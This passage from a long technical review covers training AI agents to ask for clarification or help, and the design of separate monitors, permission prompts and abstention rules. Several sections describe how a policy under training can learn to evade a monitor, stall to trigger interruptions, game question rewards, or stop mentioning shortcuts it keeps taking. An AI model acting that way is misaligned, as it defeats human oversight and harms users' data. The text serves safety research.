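Another approach starts with a complete request, removes details and rewards the model for asking about them. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) did this in *When and What to Ask* with exam questions in mathematics and medicine. In one example of their format, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "A patient presents with chest pain." One language model removes and lists the details, and another judges which of them each clarifying question targets.

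| Stage | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before the last turn | Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about part of the list | +0.8 |
| Before the last turn | Asks about the whole list | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers correctly | +1.0 |
| Last turn | Answers incorrectly | −1.0 |
| Last turn | Is still asking | −2.0 |

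After training, Qwen2.5-7B obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of conversations on AskBench, the researchers' own benchmark, up from 21.4%. Its share of right answers rose from 33.2% to 61.5%. But every training request for this skill had something missing, so the model could not learn when a question was unnecessary. On a separate set of clear tasks, the share it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5% after training. That set may be very small, since every reported rate is a multiple of 12.5%.

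Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) built a reward for questions about software problems. Their 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, asks its questions before a separate coding agent starts work. The most direct reward would be whether the agent then fixes the problem. They judged this too expensive, because the agent may take up to 30 steps for each set of questions. CLARITI instead earns the average of four scores:

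1. The share of questions that the incomplete description doesn't already answer.
2. The share that differ from each other and from questions about other problems.
3. The share that the full description does answer, as a sign that a user could answer them.
4. The average importance of the kinds of information requested.

A set of questions that fails one stage earns no credit for that stage or any later one. For the last score, Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested an agent on 700 incomplete descriptions and estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error details ranked first and implementation details second, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish this ranking firmly.

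The coding agent fixed 22.4% of 250 problems with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, 36.8% with CLARITI's, and 41.6% with the full descriptions. CLARITI, the smaller model, achieved about the same result as GPT-5 with less work for the user, asking 3.0 questions per problem instead of 5.1. When training left out the third score, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the problems, barely more than with no questions.

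CLARITI may ask few questions partly because of how its reward is calculated. All four scores are averages over the questions, so finding a second gap earns nothing extra. If a model has one good question about the error, adding an equally answerable but less important question about the expected behaviour lowers the reward. This discourages padding, but also some questions that a developer would want.

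### How an agent could exploit these rewards

Rewarding an agent for questions can teach it to ask them without improving its work. This was clearest in a smaller, 3-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk. Trained with the ambiguity bonus but without information gain, it learned to ask about as often as the version trained with both, but the F1 score of its answers after asking fell almost to zero. Any question on an ambiguous request earns the bonus, whether or not the model learns something from the reply. Li and colleagues don't report whether these questions were useless or the model failed to use the replies.

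Empty questions can also appear when training doesn't reward them. When Li and colleagues removed the bonus for the larger model, about twice as many of its questions failed. Often the model wrote a question and then gave a plausible answer without waiting for the user. In other cases it only restated the request. It looks more like the model hadn't learned to ask properly than like it was using empty questions to earn reward.

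Vijayvargiya and colleagues found two problems with their model's questions after training it by imitation. It often asked for facts already in the description, such as the exit code of a build. It also reused generic questions, such as which software version the user had, whatever the problem was. Users can easily answer both kinds of question, so a reward for answerability alone would encourage them. The first two scores in CLARITI's reward are meant to prevent this.

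The formula that Zhao and colleagues give for AskBench could reward extra rounds of questions. If training adds up the rewards from each turn, asking about half the listed details, then the rest, and then answering correctly earns 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6. Asking about everything at once and then answering correctly earns 2. The formula also doesn't exclude details the user has already supplied, so repeating a question could earn another 0.8. After training, the share of conversations with a redundant question rose from 0.3% to 3.0%. In a version trained to correct false claims in a request, the share was 14.1% on the same test. Either weakness in the formula could have contributed, but the experiments don't establish the cause.

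Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a module that can ask for clarification when one agent passes work to another. The module gets a reward of 1 if it asks and no further question is needed, -1 if it asks and another is needed, and 0 if it doesn't ask. It therefore gets 1 for asking about a clear message, because nothing remains to clarify afterwards. A penalty applies only to repeated questions, so the final reward for the whole task has to discourage the first unnecessary one.

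An agent might also try to get the user to do the task. Information gain is highest when the reply contains the right answer, so "What is the answer?" would score very well if the simulated user answered it. Li and colleagues therefore instruct their simulated user never to give figures or computed values. In their evaluation, Zhang and colleagues count a question as a failure if the simulated reply contains the target answer.

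These safeguards are harder to apply to a coding agent. When it asks, "Day first or month first?", it is right to ask directly for the answer, because only the customer knows which format she wants. But if it asks, "Which function should I change, and how?", it may leave her with most of the work. CLARITI's reward gives its second-highest weight to implementation details, which include that kind of information. A reward could distinguish the two questions only if it counted the user's effort.

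### When one question is not enough

Some requests need several questions, and an agent may learn to ask the first but not the rest. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, tested this with shopping conversations in which a customer refers to something like "that jacket" when several are on display. Before choosing an item, the model can ask up to three questions about features such as brand, price or position. It gains 1 point for the right item, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.1 for each question. A program with access to the right answer calculates how many questions are necessary.

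With two jackets left, guessing earns 0 on average, while asking one more question that separates them earns 0.9, so the reward strongly favours asking again. The table shows how often each method stopped after the necessary number of questions.

| Training method | One needed | Two needed | Three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the program | 97.8% | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| GRPO | 99.2% | 70.2% | 35.0% |
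| ArCHer | 98.5% | 64.7% | 34.2% |
| BACE | 97.8% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

Training with GRPO or ArCHer, another reinforcement learning method, started from the model that imitated the program and made it worse at the longer cases, usually because it answered when it should have asked one more question. Only 162 of the 11,082 training conversations needed exactly three questions, so the models had little chance to learn from such cases. GRPO also gives every step of an attempt the same credit, which makes it hard to learn that the second question was the one that mattered.

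One of the five GRPO runs ended up answering after a single question in 84% of the cases that needed two or more, which accounts for much of the shortfall on two-question cases. On longer cases, all five runs did worse than imitation, since their results were too close together for any of them to have matched it.

BACE, Khebour and Krishnaswamy's method, keeps the imitation-trained model frozen. That model writes one possible question and one possible answer, and a small added network chooses between them. The network also receives a summary of which items the customer's replies have left open. It learns from the same rewards as GRPO and ArCHer, but over 99% of its decisions followed the simple rule of asking while more than one item remains. All five runs made almost identical choices.

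Keeping a list of the remaining possibilities seems to have helped more than any change to the reward. With that list, a programmer could write BACE's rule by hand. The experiment supplied the initial list, however, and a list with only one item signaled to the model that no question was necessary. A builder could list the possible formats for a date column, but for most coding tasks nobody can list everything the customer might mean.

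BACE's average reward (0.940) was also almost the same as simple imitation's (0.938). Imitation can evidently teach a model to ask, although it didn't in Li and colleagues' experiment. The model here had far more examples, and each showed the best decision at that point in the conversation.

### Labels, simulated users and the price of time

All of these methods except Kong and colleagues' rely on a record of what the user meant or when a question was needed. Builders can easily produce such records by deleting details from complete requests, as Zhao and colleagues and Vijayvargiya and colleagues did. Trinh and colleagues did this by hand for their benchmark. An agent trained this way learns about the kinds of gaps its builders thought to create.

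Li and colleagues suggest replacing ambiguity labels with the model's own uncertainty. Builders could sample several answers to a request and treat the request as ambiguous if the answers differ. This would work for the date column if the samples used different formats. If the model put the month first every time, the request would look clear, and training would penalise the agent for asking a question that the customer needed it to ask.

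The simulated user matters as much as the labels. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a 3-billion-parameter model, its replies fitted the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked. The agent trained with it asked for clarification on 46.2% of ambiguous requests, down from 87.3% with GPT-4o. A 7-billion-parameter model gave fitting replies in all eight cases, and the agent trained with it asked on 85.6%. Asking less is sensible when the answers are bad, but the agent then learns how often to ask from the reliability of its simulated user, which may be very different from a real customer's.

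Using language models to judge the questions adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues had three models judge the same 50 conversations. Any two models agreed at least 96% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but they agreed exactly on the earlier turns only 60–80% of the time. The judgements used to train the model what to ask are therefore much less reliable than the judgements of its final answer.

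None of these rewards bases the penalty for a question on how long a person takes to answer it. CIGAsk penalizes the model equally for asking one question or three about a clear request, and its bonus on ambiguous requests doesn't shrink as the model asks more questions. AskBench's reward doesn't penalize useful questions. Khebour and Krishnaswamy penalize every question by 0.1, but their scripted customer answers instantly and exactly, so they chose that number without an answer time to base it on.

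## Whether a separate monitor escapes the incentive problem

A separate monitor avoids the difficulty of rewarding good questions if builders finish training the policy before they add the monitor, because the policy's reward then doesn't depend on when the monitor calls someone. *Learning When to Ask for Help* used a frozen navigation policy, so no call to the operator could change how that policy steered. A frozen policy can still react to a monitor within a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal.

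If training continues while the monitor is running, each interruption changes the reward an attempt earns, and the policy can learn to avoid interruptions even though nobody meant to reward evasion. Suppose the coding agent can overwrite last year's exports with a direct command, which the monitor detects, or with a script, which it doesn't. In a group of eight attempts under GRPO, six use the command. The customer refuses three of those, which end with a reward of 0, and the other five attempts earn 1. Each attempt with the script has an advantage of +0.77, while the attempts with the command average −0.26, so training makes the script more common.

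A policy can also learn to seek interruptions. Suppose the monitor calls a person whenever the agent makes no progress for several steps, and the person supplies the date format. If the call doesn't reduce the reward, guessing earns 0.5 on average and stalling earns 0.95, so training teaches the agent to stall.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) examines how people can repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to prevent or provoke interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its operator considers the outdoor work more important.

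One solution is for the interruption to temporarily replace the agent's action and for the learning rule to ignore the replacement. A policy is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it eventually acts as well as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, differ on this point. Both estimate an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available action next, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, even if an interruption forced it.

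A small case adapted from Orseau and Armstrong's proof shows the effect for the coding agent. The discount factor γ is 0.5. A slow method earns 0.9 at every step and never triggers the monitor. A fast method earns 1 at every step, but at the second step the monitor interrupts half the time and forces an action that earns 0.

- The slow method is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + …, or 1.8.
- Without interruptions, the fast method is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or 2.
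- With a possible interruption, the second step is worth 2 if the agent acts freely and 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.5. The fast method is then worth 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, or less if the monitor can interrupt again later.

Q-learning values the fast method at 2 and prefers it. Sarsa values it at 1.75 at most, so it learns the slow method and avoids the monitor. Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change corrects this. When an interruption forces an action, their Safe-Sarsa updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

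The guarantee for Q-learning holds only in the limit, and only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so the monitor can't interrupt every time from the start. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions caps the chance of an interruption at 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a situation, which is 90% on the 100th visit and 99% on the 10,000th. A fixed rule that always stops the agent from deleting a production database doesn't meet those conditions.

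GRPO, a policy-gradient method, is closer to Sarsa than to Q-learning because it learns from the rewards of the attempts its policy actually makes. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, classifies both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

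Real monitors also don't usually replace an action without the agent noticing. Claude Code's classifier, for example, sends the agent a refusal with a reason. If a developer trained a policy with such refusals, the refusals would be part of the task, like the rain in the warehouse example, and even a Q-learning agent would learn to avoid them.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that trying to solve the problem by leaving interrupted attempts out of the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. If the monitor stops exactly the overwrites the customer doesn't want, the remaining attempts contain only welcome overwrites, so the policy learns that overwriting without asking is always right.

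In their work on safe interruptibility, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, so the agent has nothing to learn from an interruption. If the reward leaves out the harm of overwriting the exports, a safely interruptible agent will keep trying to overwrite them, and the monitor will have to stop it every time.

### Training pressure on what a monitor reads

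A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning has a related weakness, because training can change what the agent writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

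Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have reported an improvement. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

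The same problem could affect help requests. Suppose a monitor calls the customer whenever the agent writes that it is unsure of the date format, and training penalises any attempt that leads to a call. The agent can avoid the penalty by guessing the format without saying it is unsure. Such penalties may not always backfire, though. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that including a reasoning monitor in the reward can make agents more capable and better aligned if training optimises against it only lightly.

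Claude Code's classifier avoids this problem because it judges actions without seeing the agent's reasoning. Anthropic considers monitoring actions and monitoring reasoning complementary. A check on actions can catch an agent that conceals its intentions, and a check on reasoning can catch bad intentions behind a harmless-looking action. But as the script example shows, a policy under training can also learn actions that a monitor doesn't recognise.

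### Who bears the monitor's mistakes

A separate monitor is still shaped by the incentives of whoever trains or tunes it. If it misses a dangerous command, the customer may lose her exports, while a false alarm wastes the time of the person supervising the agent. A company that hears mostly from annoyed supervisors has a reason to tune the monitor to raise fewer alarms, even if its customers would prefer more caution.

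*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty to each of these mistakes: 50 points for letting through an action that should never run, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for a needless alarm. If an action is either harmless or of the worst kind, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the chance of the worst kind exceeds 1/50, or 2%. If the penalty for a miss were only twice that for a needless alarm, the threshold would be 50%. Turan tested a monitor on 125 mostly difficult actions, and the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost all of them to a person.

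The labels used to train or test a monitor also reflect the labeler's tolerance for risk. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. It labeled 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Human reviewers could easily differ as much.

False alarms are hard to avoid because most actions don't need help. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions do. A monitor that catches 90% of them raises 9 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 actions, it raises about 50 false alarms, so fewer than one in six of its alarms is correct.

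The table compares this monitor with Claude Code's classifier, using the error rates Anthropic measured and the same assumption that 10 in 1,000 actions need help. The last column assumes that one person reviews every alarm in a single sitting and tires like the reviewer in Turan's simulation. That reviewer makes no mistakes for the first 25 alarms, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional alarm, down to 20% reliability.

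| Monitor | Alarms | Correct alarms | Dangerous actions the reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 58 | 9.0 | 7.3 |
| Claude Code's first check alone | 93 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Both of Claude Code's checks | 12 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The first check alone flags the largest number of dangerous actions, but it raises so many alarms that the tired reviewer stops the fewest. Adding the second check cuts the alarms from 93 to 12, so the reviewer stops more dangerous actions even though the checks miss one more.

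Turan's simulation shows the same effect. When the reviewer received all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the monitor sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions. These results depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan didn't measure in people.

### How people respond to approval prompts

Real reviewers may be much worse than Turan's, even when fresh. The rejection rates of Anthropic's paid testers fell from about 17% to 5% during a session. At those rates, a person would stop at most one or two of the nine dangerous actions that the first monitor in the table catches.

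The 97% approval rate among Claude Code's users doesn't by itself prove that they have stopped reading the commands, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% were harmless.

Users' settings are better evidence, because they show how many people have given up reviewing. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that allows some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules permit almost anything.

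*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so warnings alone probably won't solve the problem. Reviewing the code afterwards can't replace checking actions before approving them, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

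The prompts themselves are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in that file.

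Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people can do better under other conditions. In the experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third set standing rules to allow, ask about or never permit four kinds of action, such as spending money.

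The group with standing rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions. The reported differences imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% and the automated reviewer blocked 54%. The people approving each action were therefore at least roughly as good as the automated reviewer, while in Anthropic's study people were far worse.

The base rate may explain much of this contrast. In Yan's experiment, 39% of the actions were excessive and nobody saw more than 18 prompts, so participants had good reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary prompts. The two studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the base rate.

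### Ranking actions by reversibility

If people can read only a few prompts carefully, those prompts should be about mistakes that nobody can undo. Claude Code lets the agent edit a project's files without review partly because version control stores earlier versions, so the user can inspect the changes later.

Whether an action is reversible often depends on the circumstances. The command "git reset --hard" discards any changes the user hasn't saved to the project's history, but is harmless if there are none. So Anthropic now shows the classifier the state of the project before it judges such a command. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts also tell the user whether an action is recoverable. Before overwriting last year's exports, an agent could tell the customer whether a backup exists, which would be more helpful than showing the text of the command.

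Reversibility is still an imperfect guide. A wrong date format is easy to correct the same day, but not after the customer has sent the figures to her accountant. Reading a private file changes nothing, but if its contents leave the company, nobody can undo the disclosure.

### Limiting the number of alarms

Builders can also limit the number of alarms directly, as Hoque and colleagues did by letting the supervisor choose how often the robot calls her. But a fixed limit fails when the need for help suddenly grows. If a confusing request makes 100 of 1,000 actions dangerous, a monitor limited to 12 alarms leaves at least 88 dangerous actions unreviewed.

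Standing rules reduced prompts in Yan's experiment from 18 to 10.9 per person, but they didn't improve protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves during the simulated day. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically.

Another option is to ask about a whole plan at once. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs, cites the coding agent Devin as an example. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual permission requests, which suggests they give plans more thought, although plans may also contain more to object to. Approving a plan can't replace later checks, because many gaps show up only once the agent starts working, as Trinh and colleagues found when they removed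 an agent's access to the database.

### Retraining the monitor on logged outcomes

A monitor can learn from its mistakes if its builders record what happened after each decision. But if they train it to predict whether a person will approve an action, it will learn people's habits along with their judgement. In Yan's experiment, it would learn to allow most of the excessive actions that participants approved. The training labels should instead come from someone who checks whether the action did harm or exceeded the user's request.

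Such labels are scarce because nobody finds out what a stopped action would have done, and when the monitor wrongly allows an action, the harm may go unnoticed. Anthropic's test set of real cases in which Claude overstepped contained only 52 actions, all from employees' sessions and either denied by the employee or flagged by someone afterwards. Synthetic attacks are easier to collect. After Anthropic used Apollo's synthetic attacks to strengthen the classifier, the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's two sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns that this isn't the miss rate in ordinary use.

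Builders can look for missed cases by checking a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. In the base-rate example, the monitor allows about 942 of every 1,000 actions, and only one of those needed help. To find 50 missed cases, reviewers would have to check about 47,000 actions, and they could tire just as the people answering the prompts do.

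## The two designs compared on the same problem

A fair comparison of the two designs would give both the same task, source of help and penalty for asking. Statisticians have made this comparison mathematically for classifiers that may decline to answer. Experiments with agents are less controlled, because most also change the training data, the amount of computation or the information available to the component that decides whether to ask.

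### An extra label or a separate rule

*Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) compares two ways of building a classifier that can decline to answer. In the score-based form, the classifier scores the n possible labels and an extra "decline" label, and it declines when that label's score is at least as high as all the others. An agent whose policy treats asking for help as one more action works in much the same way. In the predictor-rejector form, a predictor h scores only the real labels, and a separate function r determines whether to use its answer. The classifier answers for input x when r(x) is above zero and declines otherwise, much as a monitor lets an agent continue or stops it.

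In both forms, a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c. For an input x whose right label is y, the losses are:

- score-based: 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{h(x) ≠ n + 1} + c × 1{h(x) = n + 1}
- predictor-rejector: 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) > 0} + c × 1{r(x) ≤ 0}

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. If c is 0.2, the best classifier of either kind declines whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%, which is Chow's rule again.

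Any predictor h and rejector r can be converted into the score-based form. The conversion sets the score for "decline" to the predictor's highest score minus r(x), so "decline" wins exactly when r(x) is zero or below. But taking the highest of several scores makes the function more complicated. Even if h and r are both linear (weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant), the score for "decline" generally isn't.

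### Where the extra label falls short

Mao and colleagues construct a problem in which this difference matters. In a simple version, the inputs are points spread evenly over a disc. In the left half, a coin flip determines each point's label. In the right half, points above the horizontal midline have label 1 and points below it have label 2. If the loss for declining is 0.2, the best rule is to decline in the left half and answer in the right, which gives an average loss of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

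The predictor-rejector form achieves this with linear functions. The rejector uses a point's horizontal position, and the predictor uses its vertical position, v.

The score-based form can give label 1 a score of v and label 2 a score of −v. The classifier then declines wherever the score for declining is at least as high as both label scores. If that score is also linear, the region where the classifier declines is a wedge, which can't exactly match the left half of the disc. If the score for declining is minus the horizontal position, the wedge covers only half of the left side. The classifier guesses on the rest of that side, which is a quarter of the disc, so its average loss is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.175. Moving the wedge to the right covers more of the coin flips but also some points that are easy to label. This lowers the loss to about 0.136 at best.

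The counterexample assumes that the weights in every linear function have the same overall size. Without this restriction, the builder could multiply the score for declining by 10. The wedge would then miss only about 3% of the disc, and the loss would fall to 0.11. Larger multiples would bring the loss as close to 0.1 as the builder likes.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a richer class of functions removes the gap. A large neural network can closely approximate the highest of several scores, so a language model that treats asking for help as an action can in principle follow any rule that a monitor with the same inputs could. The counterexample matters for small, simple models, but it gives someone building a coding agent almost no reason to prefer either design.

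A model that can represent a good rule may still fail to learn it. Mao and colleagues note that the conversion ties the score for declining to all the other scores, which makes the loss harder to minimise. Their experiments suggest that the order of training matters more than the form.

### Training in one stage or two

In one-stage training, a classifier learns to answer and to decline at the same time. In two-stage training, the predictor first learns to answer as an ordinary classifier. The researchers then freeze it and train only the part that decides when to decline. For a separate rule, the loss in the second stage is:

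1{h(x) ≠ y} × exp(r(x)) + c × exp(−r(x))

The first term penalizes the rejector for accepting wrong answers, and the second penalizes it for declining. If the predictor is right with probability p, the average loss is lowest at r(x) = ½ ln(c/(1 − p)). This is above zero exactly when the chance of an error, 1 − p, is below c. With c = 0.05, r is 0.80 for an image that the predictor gets right 99% of the time, so the classifier answers. For an image it gets right 80% of the time, r is −0.69, so the classifier declines.

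The table combines these experiments with those in a companion paper, *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023), which used the same networks, images and costs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the CIFAR datasets contain small photographs in 10 or 100 classes. The figures are average losses in percent, so lower is better. The two one-stage versions of the extra label come from earlier work and use different training losses.

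| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, extra label (first version) | 1.61 | 4.48 | 10.40 |
| One stage, extra label (second version) | 2.16 | 3.62 | 14.99 |
| One stage, separate rule | 2.22 | 3.64 | 14.99 |
| Two stages, extra label | 0.93 | 3.22 | 9.54 |
| Two stages, separate rule | 0.94 | 3.31 | 9.23 |
| Declining every image | 3.00 | 5.00 | 15.00 |

Two-stage training had the lowest loss on every dataset, whether it used the extra label or the separate rule. With two stages, the extra label was slightly better on two datasets and the separate rule on one, so it made little difference where the decision to decline was made.

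On CIFAR-100, two of the one-stage methods had almost exactly the same loss as a classifier that declines every image. They had probably learned to decline nearly everything, the same extreme that a ternary reward produced in some language models. One likely reason is that an untrained predictor is wrong most of the time, so declining gives a lower loss than answering before the predictor has improved. Two-stage training lets the predictor learn first. Gao and colleagues had a similar reason for encouraging their language models to answer in the first stage of KARL.

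Besides the order of training, the methods differed in their losses and the number of training rounds. The one-stage separate rule used a loss known to be hard to minimise, while the first stage of two-stage training used the standard one. The two-stage methods also had an extra round of training. Mao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation as well. If a rule with zero loss exists, two-stage training will find it under their assumptions, whereas common one-stage losses for the extra label may not.

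In deferral, a system passes an input to one of several experts. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, treats declining to answer as the special case with a single expert and a constant penalty. An agent's requests for help are harder to analyse than either, because help at one step changes the situations the agent faces afterwards.

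### A mentor for an agent with the wrong goal

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compared rules for when an agent should ask for help in CoinRun, a simple platform game. Goal misgeneralisation means an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often jumped over it and kept running.

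A second agent, trained on the new levels, served as the mentor. At each step, the first agent could either act or let the mentor choose the move. The researchers ran each rule on 1,000 levels and compared the rules at equal rates of asking for help, so they didn't have to decide how much to penalize each request.

- Five confidence rules asked for help when the agent's preference for one action was too weak. All five improved on playing without help, and they performed about equally well.
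- A detector called Deep SVDD learned what ordinary training data looked like and asked for help when something fell too far outside it. It worked best when it read the agent's internal features. When it read the game's images, it was barely better than the confidence rules.
- The simplest rule asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step. It clearly beat the confidence rules and did about as well as the detector.

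The confidence rules did poorly because the agent was rarely unsure when it reached the coin. It asked for help most often at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. The random rule spread its requests over the whole level, so the mentor probably took control more often while the coin was still within reach.

The researchers trained two asking policies on the new levels themselves to find out how good a rule could be. Both did far better than all the other rules, and even better than the mentor playing alone. The first policy, which received the game's images, asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received only the playing agent's internal features, asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was, apparently because the agent's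 features contained no information about the coin.

These two policies are unusually easy to compare because they differed mainly in what they could observe. The result weakens the argument that an agent is the best judge of when it needs help. An agent trained only to earn a reward can discard information that didn't affect that reward, and a monitor that relies on the agent's confidence or features then misses it too. A monitor that checks the customer's country could still catch a date format that an agent trained on American code is wrongly confident about.

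### Agents that never meet the expert in training

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, a coordination policy decides at each step whether a novice or an expert acts, so it also decides when to return control to the novice. The novice has mastered its training tasks, but the test tasks are harder or contain unfamiliar objects. Neither the expert nor the test tasks are available in advance.

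Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty equal to a fraction α of the average reward per step that the expert earns working alone. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, the average is 0.2 points per step. At α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 points per expert step, so letting the expert do everything leaves 5 points, and at α = 1 it leaves none. Danesh and colleagues combined the results for a range of values of α into a single score, so a method had to do well with both small and large penalties.

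A builder who can't consult the expert has no direct way to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues imitated the test conditions using the training tasks. They trained a deliberately weakened novice, used the original novice as the expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. Conformal prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because its guarantee requires past cases that resemble the new ones.

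This method requires some knowledge of how well the novice will do on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments in which they couldn't make the weakened novice resemble the real one closely enough. The method may therefore work less well outside the benchmark.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and even the most successful came first in only 3. Asking at random again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods in several environments. Confidence thresholds significantly outperformed the Deep SVDD detector in 10 environments, although the detector had done better in the CoinRun study when it read the agent's features. Danesh and colleagues suggest that confidence is often enough when a change mainly affects how the agent behaves, while a detector may be worth adding when the change affects how the environment looks. Builders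 can't always know in advance which kind of change to expect.

In three environments, simple rules came close to the best result that Danesh and colleagues could find. In one of them, a maze with a gap in a field of lava, the novice was confident on safe ground and much less confident at the edge. A single confidence threshold is enough when confidence falls just before a serious mistake.

Danesh and colleagues estimated the best possible result by using reinforcement learning to train coordination policies with access to the expert and the test tasks. In 10 of the 19 environments, these policies did substantially better than the best other method. The gap was especially clear on the five robot-arm tasks. In packing pairs of objects into boxes, the weakest learned policy scored 0.83 and the best threshold scored 0.73. On the other four tasks, the learned policies led by at least 21% to 40%,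 depending on the task.

The learned policies are an upper bound, because training one requires the expert and the new tasks, which a builder wouldn't have before deployment. They show that much better rules exist, but not that training could find them under the benchmark's restrictions. Calibrating the existing rules better probably wouldn't close the gap. When Danesh and colleagues chose each threshold using the real test conditions, the results hardly improved except in two games. The main limitation seems to be that a threshold on one number is too simple a rule.

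The learned policies also did better in 15 of the 19 environments when their inputs included the raw observations rather than only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. As in CoinRun, an agent trained to work alone didn't seem to develop internal signals that made it easy to tell when it needed help.

YRC-Bench compares different kinds of monitor more than it compares monitors with policies. In every method, a separate component decided when to ask for help and the novice's own policy stayed the same, so no novice learned to ask as one of its own actions. The experts are also programs, and each step of their help carries a fixed penalty, whereas a person loses more time from ten separate interruptions than from one interruption of ten steps.

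### A helper with a limited budget

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent, run by the small language model Llama 3B, that does household tasks from written descriptions of its surroundings. The instructions can be ambiguous, and people may move objects while the agent is looking for them. At any step, a separate helper can let a better-trained version of the same model choose the next action.

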